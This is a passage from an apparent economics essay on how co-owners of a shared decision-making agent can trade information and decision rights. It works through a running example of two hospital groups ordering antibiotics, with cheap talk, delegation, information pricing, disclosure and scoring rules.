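An agent with shifting weights turns every disagreement into a bet of this kind, so the cost of sharing a forecast follows from the theorem of Critch and Russell. The agent multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what it then observed. Let *p*(*o*) be Alice's probability for an observation *o* and *q*(*o*) be Bob's. Each observation adds ln[*q*(*o*)/*p*(*o*)] to the logarithm of the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's. If Bob's forecast is accurate, the average addition is

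Σ *q*(*o*) ln[*q*(*o*)/*p*(*o*)]

This is the *relative entropy* between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero if the forecasts are identical and positive otherwise.

If Bob gives green a probability of 0.9 and Alice gives it 0.1, the relative entropy is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or 1.76 nats per cake. If they shared ten cakes and nine were green, the ratio of his weight to hers would grow by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. Smaller disagreements shift the weights much more slowly. If Bob gave green 0.55 and Alice gave it 0.45, the relative entropy would be 0.02 nats per cake, and it would take about 88 cakes to shift the weights as much, on average, as one cake does in the first case.

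If Bob shares his evidence and Alice adopts his forecast, the weights stop moving and he loses the weight he expected to gain, so he will want something in return. But Alice trusts her own forecast as much as Bob trusts his. She expects the weights to move towards her at the same rate, so she will not see what he is giving up.

Harbour faces the same loss if the hospitals' agent has shifting weights. Suppose the agent scores Harbour's forecasts without showing them to Northfield. Harbour knows which winter is coming and Northfield gives each an even chance, so one winter raises the log ratio of Harbour's weight to Northfield's by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and cuts Northfield's weight from 1/2 to 1/3. Harbour could therefore ask Northfield to drop to 1/3 straight away in exchange for the forecasts. Northfield could accept, since the lowest weight it would accept is 0.29. If the deal covered two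 winters, Harbour could ask for 1/5 by the same reasoning. Northfield would also be worse off without a deal over two winters, because its weight would shrink anyway.

Relative entropy measures influence rather than benefit. Adding 1.76 nats to equal weights would give Bob a weight of 0.85. Above 2/3 he gets the whole cake whatever its colour, so he would receive 30 when he had expected only 27 from the bet. Owners who keep their weights fixed between trades avoid this problem, because Harbour then has no future gain in weight to protect.

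### How early information can destroy insurance

Information can also harm people who have no disagreements. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community whose members each have 100 units of corn now. Next year each will have 200 units in one state of the world and 80 in the other. They all give the first state a 60% probability, and they can trade claims to future corn.

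Someone who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell 80 soon-to-be-worthless claims for 40 units of present corn, then use that corn to buy 133 more units for next year. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone keeps the corn they already had. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a lot to be the only one who had it.

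The community may even pay to prevent the announcement. When people start with different holdings and plan to trade, early news determines who is rich before they can insure one another. Economists call this loss of insurance the *Hirshleifer effect*.

Suppose an outbreak will strike either Northfield's region or Harbour's, with equal probability. The group it spares will end the year with a surplus of $9 million, and the other with $1 million. Each group values money by its square root, so an extra million matters less to it the more it already has. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets $5 million, which has a value of about 2.24, the square root of 5.

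If Harbour announces which region is in danger before the groups sign, the safe group will refuse to share. Before the announcement, each group therefore has an even chance of scoring 3 or 1. The average score is 2, the same as the score for a guaranteed $4 million, so each group would pay up to $1 million to keep the results secret until they had signed.

Results that improve decisions can still be worth announcing early. If a warning let the agent send staff to the right region, the warning would need to save the group there about $1.17 million to make up for the lost insurance. The groups do best if they sign the insurance agreement before releasing the results, because they then get both the insurance and the better decisions.

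Hirshleifer found that secret knowledge does not improve production even when better production is possible. In a second version of the model, people can invest one unit of corn to grow 2.5 more units in one of the two states, but they must choose which. Claims on corn in the second state sell for more, so someone who secretly knows that the first state is coming will still grow corn for the second and sell the claims. People grow corn for the state that is coming only when the news is public. For co-owners, the step comparable to making the news public is getting the results to the agent that places the order.

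Disagreement can also make people spend too much on finding things out. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners who each expect to win $90 may still split the cost. Alice and Bob might likewise pay to have their cake's colour tested, even though neither cares what colour it is.

### Selling part of the information

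Harbour can disclose some of its results and withhold the rest. It doesn't know how much Northfield has already worked out, so it can't be sure what Northfield would give in return. Bergemann and colleagues model a seller in this position who offers a menu of reports, each at a fixed price.

In their example, the buyer chooses between A and B and earns 1 for being right. One type of buyer thinks A has a 20% chance of being right, and the other thinks it has a 70% chance. Complete information is worth 0.2 to the first type, who would otherwise choose B and be right 80% of the time. It is worth 0.3 to the second. A seller who offers only complete information can charge at most 0.2 if both types are to buy it.

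The seller can earn more by charging 0.3 for complete information and offering a weaker report for 0.16. The weaker report is always "B" when B is right. When A is right, it is "A" four times in five and "B" otherwise. Both types value this report at exactly its price, so the first type buys it and the second type gains nothing by choosing it over complete information. If the two types are equally common, the seller's average revenue rises from 0.20 to 0.23.

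Bergemann and colleagues proved that when there are two possible facts and two possible choices, the seller never needs to offer more than two reports, one of which is complete. If all buyers would make the same choice without a report, it is best to sell complete information at a single price. They also found that the seller should not weaken a report by adding unbiased noise. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that random noise can be optimal in a different situation, where the seller knows what the buyer believes but not what decision the buyer faces.

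A co-owner who exchanges information for weight gains much less from partial disclosure. For example, Alice and Bob own the two projects discussed earlier at equal weights. Bob knows which project is right but can't tell whether Alice gives project A a 20% or a 70% chance. She would accept a weight of 0.40 in exchange for full disclosure if her estimate is 20%, and 0.35 if it is 70%.

Bob could copy the menu above by offering full disclosure for a weight of 0.35, or a weaker report for 0.42. The weaker report must identify project A only 76% of the time when A is right, or the second type of Alice would prefer it. If both types are equally likely, Bob expects 60.1 from this menu, compared with 60 from disclosing everything for a weight of 0.40. The menu gains him almost nothing because the weaker report sometimes leads the agent to the wrong project. This lowers average output from 100 to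 97.6, and Bob bears more than half of that loss. Co-owners who share the agent's output should therefore start from full disclosure for a single weight.

Menus may not be enough if the owners have different priors. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) notes that a menu is as good as any back-and-forth procedure when all buyer types share a prior, but that a more elaborate procedure may earn the seller more when they do not.

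### Buyers with information of their own

Northfield has its own admissions data, so the value of Harbour's results depends on which of Northfield's mistakes they would correct. *Selling Supplemental Information* (Skënderaj, 2026) gives the example of a concert promoter whose customers are 30% students, who will pay $50, and 70% professionals, who will pay $100. With no data, the promoter earns the most by charging everyone $100, which brings in $70 per potential customer. A promoter who knows which customers live in houses and which in apartments can earn $73.40. One who could identify every student would earn $85.

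A data broker does not know whether the promoter has the housing data. It offers complete data for $15 and a list of who is married for $11.60. In this example, the only married customers are students in houses and professionals in apartments. The list is worthless alone, but together with the housing data it identifies each customer as a student or a professional. Promoters of each type buy the product meant for them and pay exactly what it is worth to them.

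Skënderaj proved that the seller can always capture the full value of the information when the buyer has only two possible actions. The seller offers each type of buyer a signal to switch or stay, which corrects exactly the mistakes that type would have made. With more actions, this can fail because correcting one mistake may be worth more to one buyer than to another.

Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024), in *Selling Training Data*, reached a less favourable result for the seller. In their example, a company buys data to improve a classifier that blocks harmful AI responses. Its current classifier wrongly blocks 20 of every 100 safe responses and lets through 40 of every 100 harmful ones, so it is right 70% of the time. The seller wants to offer a cheaper dataset to a second company with a slightly different mix of errors. This dataset corrects all the errors on harmful responses but only 55% of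 those on safe ones.

The first company can buy that cheaper dataset and retune its own classifier to let everything through. Its only mistakes are then of the type that the new data correct, so its accuracy reaches 100%. Once the seller accounts for this, its best option in the example is to offer complete data at one price.

Skënderaj's broker can tailor data to the customers whom the promoter would misclassify, whereas Huang and colleagues assume that, for any given true answer, the seller's errors are unrelated to the buyer's. Harbour could sell Northfield a list of corrections only if it knew which cases Northfield was likely to get wrong. Without that knowledge, its position is closer to that of the training-data seller.

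### When the holder should withhold

The two hospital groups may compete for patients or staff, in which case a better decision by Northfield harms Harbour. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) measures this harm with a number τ, the seller's loss when the buyer chooses correctly, relative to the buyer's benefit. If a report raises the buyer's chance of being right by ε, the buyer will pay at most ε and the seller loses τε, so the seller's profit is at most (1 − τ)ε. If τ is 1 or more, the seller can do no better than withhold everything.

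Below that point, competition changes what the seller offers. When the two types of buyer give A a 20% and a 70% chance and there is no competition, the seller should add the weaker report once the second type makes up more than 2/7 of buyers. At τ = 0.5, the formula of Falconer and colleagues lowers this threshold to 1/6. When beliefs vary continuously, competition close to the limit can have the opposite effect, making a single price for complete information optimal.

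Their seller gains only the price, but a co-owner who sells information also benefits when the buyer makes a better decision. In the hospital example at equal weights, the results spare each group 4 units of harm. If Harbour loses 4τ through competition and Northfield can pay in money, both can gain as long as 4 + 4 exceeds 4τ, so the limit on τ is 2 instead of 1.

Rivals who each hold part of the relevant information have a further reason not to share it. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) models firms that each have a rough estimate of demand and then decide how much to produce. A platform collects their estimates, adds random noise, and returns a pooled forecast only to the firms that contributed. With two similar firms and no other source of information, no amount of noise makes sharing worthwhile. Noise hides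 each firm's estimate from its rival, but it also makes the pooled forecast less useful.

Sharing becomes possible if the platform adds a good enough forecast of its own. If that forecast falls slightly short, some noise can still make sharing possible. With more than two firms, the threat of losing access to everyone else's estimates can be enough, even without noise or a forecast from the platform.

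The firms in this model receive neither money nor control for what they share, so the model does not rule out a trade between two co-owners. It does suggest first trying an arrangement in which neither group gives up decision rights. If the hospitals' agent makes useful forecasts from data that neither group supplied, the owners could agree to show those forecasts only to a group that contributes its own results. Harbour might then disclose its results without asking for any of Northfield's weight.

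## Choosing between asking for information and handing over the decision

Harbour may be unable to give Northfield results that Northfield can check. Harbour's forecast might rest on its epidemiologists' judgement, or on patient records that it isn't allowed to share. Northfield can still ask Harbour what to expect and place the order itself, but Harbour may slant its answer. Or Northfield can let Harbour place the order and accept that the result will suit Harbour better.

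### The standard model

Economists usually compare these options in a model with one decision and one fact that only one owner knows. The fact is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The uninformed owner wants the decision to equal θ, and the informed owner wants it to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each owner's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal.

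Let 0 stand for an order of 10,000 courses and 1 for an order of 20,000. Northfield's ideal order is then θ, and a bias of 0.2 means Harbour wants 2,000 more courses than Northfield does. The uninformed owner starts with full control in this model, so assume the agent follows only Northfield's instructions on antibiotic orders. If Northfield learns nothing, its best order is 15,000 courses, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

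### Why talk conveys only rough information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much an informed party can convey by cheap talk. Harbour cannot credibly give exact figures, because it would add 2,000 to each one if Northfield believed them. Once Northfield expected that, the figures would lose their meaning.

Vague statements can still be honest. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and Harbour says only whether Northfield's ideal order is below or above 11,000. Northfield orders 10,500 if the answer is "below" and 15,500 if it is "above", since these are the midpoints of the two ranges. When Northfield's ideal is exactly 11,000, Harbour's is 13,000, halfway between the two possible orders, so Harbour doesn't mind which it gets. Harbour prefers the smaller order when Northfield's ideal is below 11,000 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

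An even split at 15,000 would not work. Northfield would order either 12,500 or 17,500. If Northfield's ideal were 14,000, Harbour would want 16,000, so it would falsely answer "above" to get the larger order. Harbour will answer truthfully only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Three ranges fit only if the bias *b* is below 1/12, and two fit only if it is below 1/4. If Harbour wants at least 2,500 extra courses, Northfield can learn nothing by asking.

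With *N* ranges, Northfield's average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

At a bias of 0.2, two ranges are possible and the loss is 0.061. Asking is only slightly better than guessing, because Harbour answers "above" nine times out of ten.

### A noisy decision or a biased one

If Harbour places the order, it always orders θ + *b*, so Northfield loses *b*². At a bias of 0.2, Northfield would lose 0.04 by delegating and 0.061 by asking, so it should delegate. At a bias of 0.4, it would lose 0.16 by delegating. Asking is useless at that bias, but Northfield would lose only 0.083 by ordering 15,000 without any information, so it should keep control unless Harbour pays for it.

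Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegation is better than communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uninformed party's uncertainty. When all values of θ are equally likely, delegation is better whenever communication would convey any information. When it would convey none, delegation still beats guessing up to a bias of about 0.29, where *b*² reaches 1/12. Less uncertainty lowers this limit. If Northfield knew that its ideal order was between 14,000 and 16,000, its expected loss from guessing would be only 0.003, and it should not delegate even if Harbour wanted just 2,000 more.

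Dessein found that when an uninformed party such as Northfield delegates a decision, keeping a veto as protection usually makes it worse off unless the conflict is extreme. If Northfield can block an order, Harbour has to choose orders that Northfield will accept, so the order again becomes a message that Harbour has reason to distort.

Dessein also identified cases in which it is best to delegate to an intermediary. A shared agent can be that intermediary, because its ideal order lies between those of its owners. At a bias of 0.2, the best intermediary's ideal order is about 1,450 courses larger than Northfield's, and the agent's would match it if Northfield's weight were 0.27. Harbour could then tell the agent which of three ranges the ideal order fell in, and Northfield's loss would be 0.038 instead of 0.04. The gain is tiny, and at a bias of 0.4 no intermediary does better than guessing.

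### Selling the decision before anyone knows the facts

Delegation makes sense over a wider range of biases when the two sides can exchange money. In Foerster and Habermacher's model, they sign a contract before the informed party learns θ, and one may care more about the decision than the other.

Say that one unit of loss costs Northfield $1 million and costs Harbour *k* times as much. At a bias of 0.4, handing over the decision raises Northfield's loss from 0.083 to 0.16. Northfield therefore needs at least 0.077, or $77,000, to agree. Harbour's loss falls from 0.243 to zero, because an order of 15,000 misses its ideal by 4,000 on average and also takes no account of the season. Harbour can afford the payment if

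0.243*k* > 0.077

so it must care at least 0.32 times as much about the order as Northfield does. The general condition is

*k* > (*b*² − σ²)/(*b*² + σ²)

where σ² is the uncertainty that remains after cheap talk, measured as a variance. If σ² is larger than *b*², the right-hand side is negative and Northfield will delegate without a payment. This is the case at a bias of 0.2, where Harbour could even charge a fee for taking the decision on. If Harbour would otherwise tell it nothing, Northfield would pay up to $43,000.

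Who proposes the contract greatly affects the price but not who ends up with control. If the groups care equally and the bias is 0.4, control changes hands for $77,000 if Harbour proposes, $243,000 if Northfield proposes, and $160,000 if they split the gain evenly.

But both sides have to know *k*. If Northfield sets the price, Harbour has good reason to say it hardly cares about antibiotics. Foerster and Habermacher assume that the effects of delegation are common knowledge, but acknowledge that lobbying and misrepresentation inside an organisation could distort who gets authority.

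### Selling the decision when one owner already knows

If Harbour already has its test results, the price it offers or accepts could reveal what it has found. *Three Essays on Bargaining over Decision Rights and Contests* (Lim, 2010) analyses this situation in early versions of the two papers on authority that Lim later published. In both, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the two sides care equally about the decision.

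#### Harbour makes the offer

Northfield cannot learn from an accepted offer how much a large order matters to Harbour, because there can be only one accepted price. If Northfield would accept both $100,000 and $120,000, Harbour would always offer $100,000, even when a large order matters more to it.

At a bias of 0.4, that price can be anywhere from $77,000 to $160,000. Below $77,000, Northfield would rather keep control and order 15,000. Harbour never needs to pay more than $160,000, because its bias costs Northfield $160,000 in total, so Northfield would accept any higher offer even if refusing would leave it perfectly informed.

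Between these limits, the price depends on what Northfield would conclude from a lower offer. Suppose it expects $120,000 and would take anything less as a sign that the winter will be as mild as possible. It would refuse a lower offer and order 10,000. Harbour always wants at least 14,000, so that order would lose it at least $160,000, and it would rather pay the $120,000. Lim doubted that such beliefs are reasonable, because Harbour would like to pay less whatever it knew, so a low offer is no evidence of a mild winter. If Northfield reasons this way, the price falls to $77,000.

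Offers can carry information if Northfield sometimes refuses them at random. In an example based on Lim's construction, Harbour offers $130,000 if Northfield's ideal order is below 16,000, and about $147,000 if it is above. Northfield refuses each offer 3.6% of the time. When it refuses, it orders 13,000 after the low offer or 18,000 after the high one. Harbour is willing to offer more when it wants a large order because Northfield will then order more if it refuses. Lim proved that the ranges of ideal orders sharing an offer can be made as narrow as one likes, so that the offers reveal the ideal order almost exactly. But I would not expect two hospital groups to behave this way, since Northfield is indifferent between accepting and refusing and has no reason to refuse exactly 3.6% of the time.

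#### Northfield names the price

Northfield could ask for $160,000, which Harbour would pay regardless of what it knew, but Northfield does better by asking for more and accepting that Harbour will sometimes refuse. The best price in Lim's example is (1/4 + *b*)², or about $422,500 at a bias of 0.4.

Harbour pays this only if Northfield's ideal order is above 15,000. If Harbour refuses, Northfield infers that its ideal is below 15,000 and orders 12,500, the midpoint of the remaining range. When the ideal is exactly 15,000, Harbour wants 19,000. An order of 12,500 would be 6,500 too low and cost Harbour $422,500, so Harbour is indifferent between paying and refusing.

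This leaves some of Harbour's information unused. If Northfield would want 14,000 knowing the facts and Harbour wants 18,000, Harbour refuses and Northfield orders 12,500, which is too small for both groups. Their average losses add up to $181,000, compared with $160,000 if Harbour always took over.

#### Talking before naming the price

Lim then let the informed party speak before the other side named its price, and found an equilibrium in which it tells the whole truth, however large the bias. It works like this at a bias of 0.4:

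1. Harbour reports Northfield's ideal order truthfully.
2. Northfield asks for $160,000, whatever the report.
3. Harbour pays and places the order.

Harbour gains nothing by lying because the price is the same whatever it reports. It pays because Northfield would treat a refusal as a sign that Harbour had lied and that the winter would be very mild, and would order only 10,000. Although nobody uses the honest report to choose the order, it keeps Northfield from asking for more than $160,000. At a higher price, Harbour would refuse and Northfield would act on the report. Its order would then miss Harbour's ideal by 4,000, which would cost Harbour exactly $160,000.

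The threat looks odd because Northfield believes the report until Harbour refuses to pay, and then disregards it. Lim answered that Harbour would be indifferent between paying and refusing only in the mildest winter, so Northfield can sensibly conclude from a refusal that the winter is the mildest one.

I think a more serious problem is that Northfield has a reason to avoid the conversation. If it names its price without listening, it comes out $121,000 ahead on average, after subtracting its losses from bad orders. If it listens first, it only breaks even. Even if the conversation takes place, there is another equilibrium in which Harbour says nothing useful and Northfield asks for $422,500. The tests Lim used to rule out this equilibrium work only for some biases below 0.25.

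### Why the timing and the proposer matter

The table compares the possible sales at a bias of 0.4 when both groups care equally about the order.

| When they agree a price | Who names it | Price | How often Harbour takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Harbour | $77,000 | Always |
| Before the tests | Northfield | $243,000 | Always |
| After the tests | Harbour | $77,000 to $160,000 | Always |
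| After the tests, without talking | Northfield | $422,500 | Half the time |
| After the tests and an honest report | Northfield | $160,000 | Always |

Before the tests, control is worth $243,000 to Harbour on average, and both groups can work this out. After the tests, its value depends on the result. If Northfield's ideal is 11,000, Harbour wants 15,000, which Northfield would have ordered anyway, so control is worth nothing to Harbour. If Northfield's ideal is 20,000, control is worth $810,000. Northfield can't tell these cases apart, so it asks a high price and risks a refusal.

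This difficulty does not arise when Harbour names the price. Handing over the decision leaves Northfield with an order 4,000 too large in every season, so Harbour knows how much compensation is enough. The groups should agree on a price before Harbour runs its tests or, if it has already run them, let Harbour make the offer.

Harbour does not always benefit from talking early. Foerster and Habermacher point out that an informed party who sets the terms should never give advice before the contract, because the other side will then pay less for what remains. In Lim's model, however, Northfield sets the terms, and talking first reduces Harbour's loss from $302,000 to $160,000.

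### Delegating within limits

Northfield can also let Harbour decide within limits, rather than keeping the whole decision or handing it all over. When no money changes hands, the best limit in the standard model is a maximum of 1 − *b*, where *b* is the bias. At a bias of 0.4, Harbour may order up to 16,000 courses.

Harbour gets its ideal order as long as Northfield's ideal is below 12,000. Above that, Harbour orders the maximum of 16,000. Northfield then knows only that its own ideal is between 12,000 and 20,000, and 16,000 is the best order given that information. Northfield's loss is 0.075, compared with 0.083 if it guesses. Harbour's loss also falls, from 0.243 to 0.171. Limits of this kind help whenever the bias is below 0.5.

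Limits are also useful when Harbour can pay. Foerster and Habermacher found that an informed party would offer to restrict itself, because a restriction lowers the compensation it owes. At a bias of 0.4 and with equal stakes, Harbour would promise never to order more than 20,000. This limit costs Harbour $21,000 because some orders are smaller than it would like, but it reduces Harbour's payment from $77,000 to $34,000.

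If Harbour cares only a fifth as much about the order as Northfield does, it can't afford to buy unrestricted control. But with a limit of about 17,300, Northfield would be slightly better off than if it guessed, so Harbour doesn't need to pay. Once the groups can set limits, keeping the decision is never Northfield's best option in this example, and Harbour no longer has to care at least 0.32 times as much as Northfield.

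#### Keeping the decision but shortening the list

Northfield may not want to promise to obey Harbour. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal limited authority for principal*, studied a weaker commitment, in which the uninformed party rules out some options in advance, listens to a recommendation, and then chooses freely from the rest. They compare this to academic tenure, where a university commits in advance to either promoting or dismissing a candidate at the end of the probationary period.

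At a bias of 0.4, the best list has two orders, 14,100 and 15,900. Harbour recommends the smaller one if Northfield's ideal is below 11,000 and the larger one otherwise, and Northfield does best by following the recommendation. Its loss is 0.075, almost the same as under delegation with a maximum. At a bias of 0.2, the best list is 12,900 and 17,100, with a loss of 0.039.

The list works because it stops Northfield from exploiting Harbour's recommendations. After a recommendation of 14,100, Northfield would like to order 10,500, but if it could, Harbour would stop making that recommendation. Adding options to the list can increase Northfield's loss for the same reason. At a bias of 0.2, Northfield could use a list of three orders, but its loss would rise to 0.043 because keeping it from picking a lower order would require spacing the orders further apart than is useful.

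This arrangement suits a shared agent. Kolotilin and colleagues mention companies that configure their software to stop managers from making certain decisions. Co-owners could similarly have a separate program block any order not on the list. Northfield would keep its decision right, and Harbour would need to trust only the program.

### Limiting what the informed owner learns

The groups could limit what Harbour finds out instead of limiting Harbour's choices. Economists call designing information to influence someone's decision *persuasion*. Foerster and Habermacher report a 2025 result by Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk that, under standard assumptions, restricting an agent's choices and restricting its information are equivalent problems, so a solution to one can be converted into a solution to a corresponding version of the other.

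The conversion is mathematical, and Northfield can't simply replace a limit on orders with the matching limit on knowledge. For example, Harbour orders the maximum of 16,000 whenever Northfield's ideal is above 12,000. If Harbour had no maximum but knew from its test only that the ideal was above 12,000, it would estimate the ideal at 16,000, add its usual 4,000, and order 20,000.

Rough information can still help when Northfield keeps the decision. Suppose the bias is 0.2 and Harbour's test shows only whether Northfield's ideal is below or above 15,000. Northfield would order 12,500 after a low report and 17,500 after a high one. Harbour would report either result honestly, because after a low result it would want 14,500 on average, which is closer to 12,500 than to 17,500, and after a high result it would want 19,500. Northfield's loss is 0.021, about half of what it would lose by delegating.

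If Harbour had exact results, it would lie in some of these cases, as the even split showed earlier. With the rougher test, it tells the truth because it doesn't know how close the ideal is to 15,000. The groups therefore have to choose the rougher test before Harbour runs a better one, and Northfield has to be sure that Harbour has no other source of information. At a bias of 0.4, Harbour would not stay honest even with the rougher test.

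The next table gives Northfield's average loss under the arrangements that need no payment. In one of them, Harbour reports to a neutral mediator, who advises Northfield according to a fixed rule. Lim gives the loss under the best such rule as *b*(1 − *b*)/3.

| Arrangement | Bias 0.2 | Bias 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield guesses | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Northfield asks Harbour | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Harbour reports to a mediator | 0.053 | 0.080 |
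| Harbour decides freely | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Northfield chooses from two permitted orders | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| Harbour decides up to a maximum | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Harbour runs a rough test and reports it | 0.021 | Not honest |

At a bias of 0.4, even the best of these reduces Northfield's loss from guessing, which is 0.083, by only about a tenth. But if Harbour buys the right to decide for $160,000, Northfield's average net loss is zero and Harbour's is 0.16, so both are better off than when Harbour decides subject to a maximum. Lim found that this holds for any bias above 0.375.

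After a sale, Harbour decides freely, and the two groups' losses total 0.16. If the agent instead knew the facts and gave both groups equal weight, it would order halfway between their ideals, and the losses would total 0.08. Giving Harbour weight in the agent's decision in exchange for disclosure is therefore better than a sale if Northfield can verify what Harbour discloses.

### When decisions depend on each other

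The hospitals may have several decisions to make, and each group may know something the other does not. Suppose each group has to choose how much of a new antibiotic to stock. Each knows the resistance in its own region, but both save on training and storage if they stock similar amounts.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions in this position. In the centralised version, both managers report to a headquarters that values the divisions equally and makes both decisions, much as a shared agent with equal weights would. In the decentralised version, the managers talk to each other and each makes one decision. The managers' reports are cheap talk in both versions.

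Alonso and colleagues found that a strong need for coordination does not always call for central control, because it also changes how honestly people report. A headquarters that wants the regions' decisions to match will compromise between them, so each manager exaggerates how unusual their own region is. The more important it is to match, the more headquarters compromises and the more the managers exaggerate. If the managers make their own decisions instead, each pays more attention to the other's plans as matching becomes more important, and both have less reason to exaggerate.

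For example, suppose each manager puts a weight of 0.75 on their own division and 0.25 on the other. If matching matters as much as fitting local conditions, 7% of the original uncertainty remains after the managers report to headquarters, and 12% after they talk to each other. If matching matters four times as much, the figures are 9% and 11%. Headquarters still learns more than the managers learn from each other, but by a smaller margin.

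Separate control is always better when the weight each manager puts on their own division is between 0.5 and 17/28 (about 0.61). It is also better when coordination matters little. Central control is better when that weight is above 17/28 and coordination is important enough.

Two independent hospital groups are probably closer to the selfish end. If each cares only about itself, the formulas favour letting the shared agent make both decisions once a mismatch matters about a fifth as much as a poor local fit. This assumes that the agent values both groups equally. If one group can change the agent's weights, the other has less reason to report honestly.

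Northfield could also hand over one of two linked decisions to get better advice on the other. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) found that sharing control can improve communication when the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as might be true of antibiotics and extra treatment beds. If the activities are substitutes, such as two drugs for the same infection, sharing control makes communication worse, and the uninformed party should keep both decisions.

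### Choosing an arrangement

If the law or the owners' budgets rule out payments, Harbour may be able to offer Northfield more control over another decision instead. Suppose the two groups also share the agent's orders for surgical gloves at equal weights. Both know all the facts about gloves, but their ideal orders differ by 10,000 boxes, and an error of 10,000 boxes is as bad for each of them as an error of 10,000 courses. If Harbour lets Northfield's weight over gloves rise from 0.5 to about 0.58, Northfield gains the 0.077 it needs in exchange for the antibiotic decision. Harbour loses 0.091 on gloves and gains 0.243 on antibiotics. The exchange works best when the groups disagree strongly about the second decision, because a small change in weight then makes a large difference to them.

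The table covers decisions that Northfield controls at the start. It assumes that both groups care equally about them and that Northfield can't verify Harbour's information.

| Situation | If Harbour can pay or be paid | If no money can change hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bias below 0.25 | Harbour decides within a loose limit, and Northfield may owe it a fee | Harbour decides up to a maximum, or runs a rough test and reports the result |
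| Bias from 0.25 to 0.5 | Harbour decides within a loose limit, and pays Northfield if the bias is large | Harbour decides up to a maximum, or Northfield chooses from a short list |
| Bias above 0.5 | Harbour buys the decision and accepts a limit | Northfield guesses, or takes weight over another decision as payment |
| Harbour already knows the facts | Harbour makes the offer, or reports before Northfield names a price | A maximum or a short list still works, but a rough test comes too late |
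| Each group knows something about two linked decisions | The groups can also pay to change who decides | The shared agent makes both decisions if the groups are selfish and coordination matters, and otherwise each group makes its own |

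## Getting honest reports when influence is the reward

What Harbour reports affects what the agent does now. If Northfield gives Harbour influence in exchange for the report, the report also affects how much control Harbour has later. Either effect can give Harbour a reason to report falsely.

In the example of Alice and Bob's cake, suppose both are 10% sure that the cake is red. If both report this, their weights stay equal and the agent splits the cake, giving each of them a value of 20. Alice does better by claiming to be 30% sure. If the cake is red, the agent treats her as the better forecaster, her weight rises to 0.75, and she gets the whole cake, which is worth 30 to her. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.44 and they still split it. Her expected value rises to 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, while Bob's falls to 18.

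An owner can also exaggerate its fallback. In the earlier example of a commercial secret, the groups could agree on any weight for Northfield between 0.29 and 0.43. If Northfield convinces Harbour that an agent of its own would cut Northfield's harm from 8 to 5.5, the lowest weight it would accept appears to be 0.41. If it claims 5, that minimum appears to be 0.44, which is above Harbour's limit of 0.43, so Harbour rejects a deal that would have helped both.

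Harbour should ask for proof, such as a supplier's written offer. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser proved in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (2026) that, in the sale of a single good, claims nobody can check help neither buyer nor seller.

The remedy for dishonesty depends on whether and when Northfield can check what Harbour says. Northfield can check laboratory records immediately and a forecast after the winter, but it may never find out what Harbour's epidemiologists really thought.

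### Facts that Harbour can prove

Harbour may have to disclose facts it can prove even if Northfield offers nothing for them. Suppose Harbour's records show whether Northfield's ideal order is 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 courses, all equally likely. Harbour can withhold the records but can't forge them. At equal weights, the agent orders 2,000 more than its best estimate of Northfield's ideal, and Harbour wants 4,000 more than Northfield's actual ideal.

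1. If silence revealed nothing, the agent would respond to it by ordering 14,000. When the records show 14,000, Harbour wants 18,000, so it discloses them and gets 16,000.
2. Silence now means that the records show 10,000 or 12,000, so the agent responds with 13,000. When they show 12,000, Harbour discloses them and gets 14,000.
3. Silence now means 10,000. The agent orders 12,000, and Harbour gains nothing by hiding the records.

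Economists call this *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of the argument in 1981, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains it using companies that hold good or bad news. Because of unraveling, Harbour can't credibly threaten to stay silent until Northfield gives up some weight. Northfield should trade weight for provable facts only if disclosure has a real cost, or if Harbour wouldn't otherwise run the tests.

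The argument fails if Harbour may have no results. Suppose there is an even chance that its laboratory never ran the test, and Harbour has no way to prove that the test wasn't run. Harbour will still disclose a result of 12,000 or 14,000, but it will hide a result of 10,000. If Harbour reports nothing, the agent estimates Northfield's ideal at 11,500 and orders 13,500, which is almost what Harbour wants in a mild winter.

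In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt their company's earnings. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) concludes that managers disclose only part of what they know when investors can't tell whether a manager is withholding information or has none. The hospitals could avoid this problem by having the agent log every sample that reaches the laboratory, so that Northfield knows when a result exists.

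### Forecasts that events will check

Northfield can score a forecast once the winter is over. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. The table shows Harbour's average penalty under three rules if it believes a bad winter is 70% likely.

| Harbour's report | Absolute error | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
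| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Unlimited |

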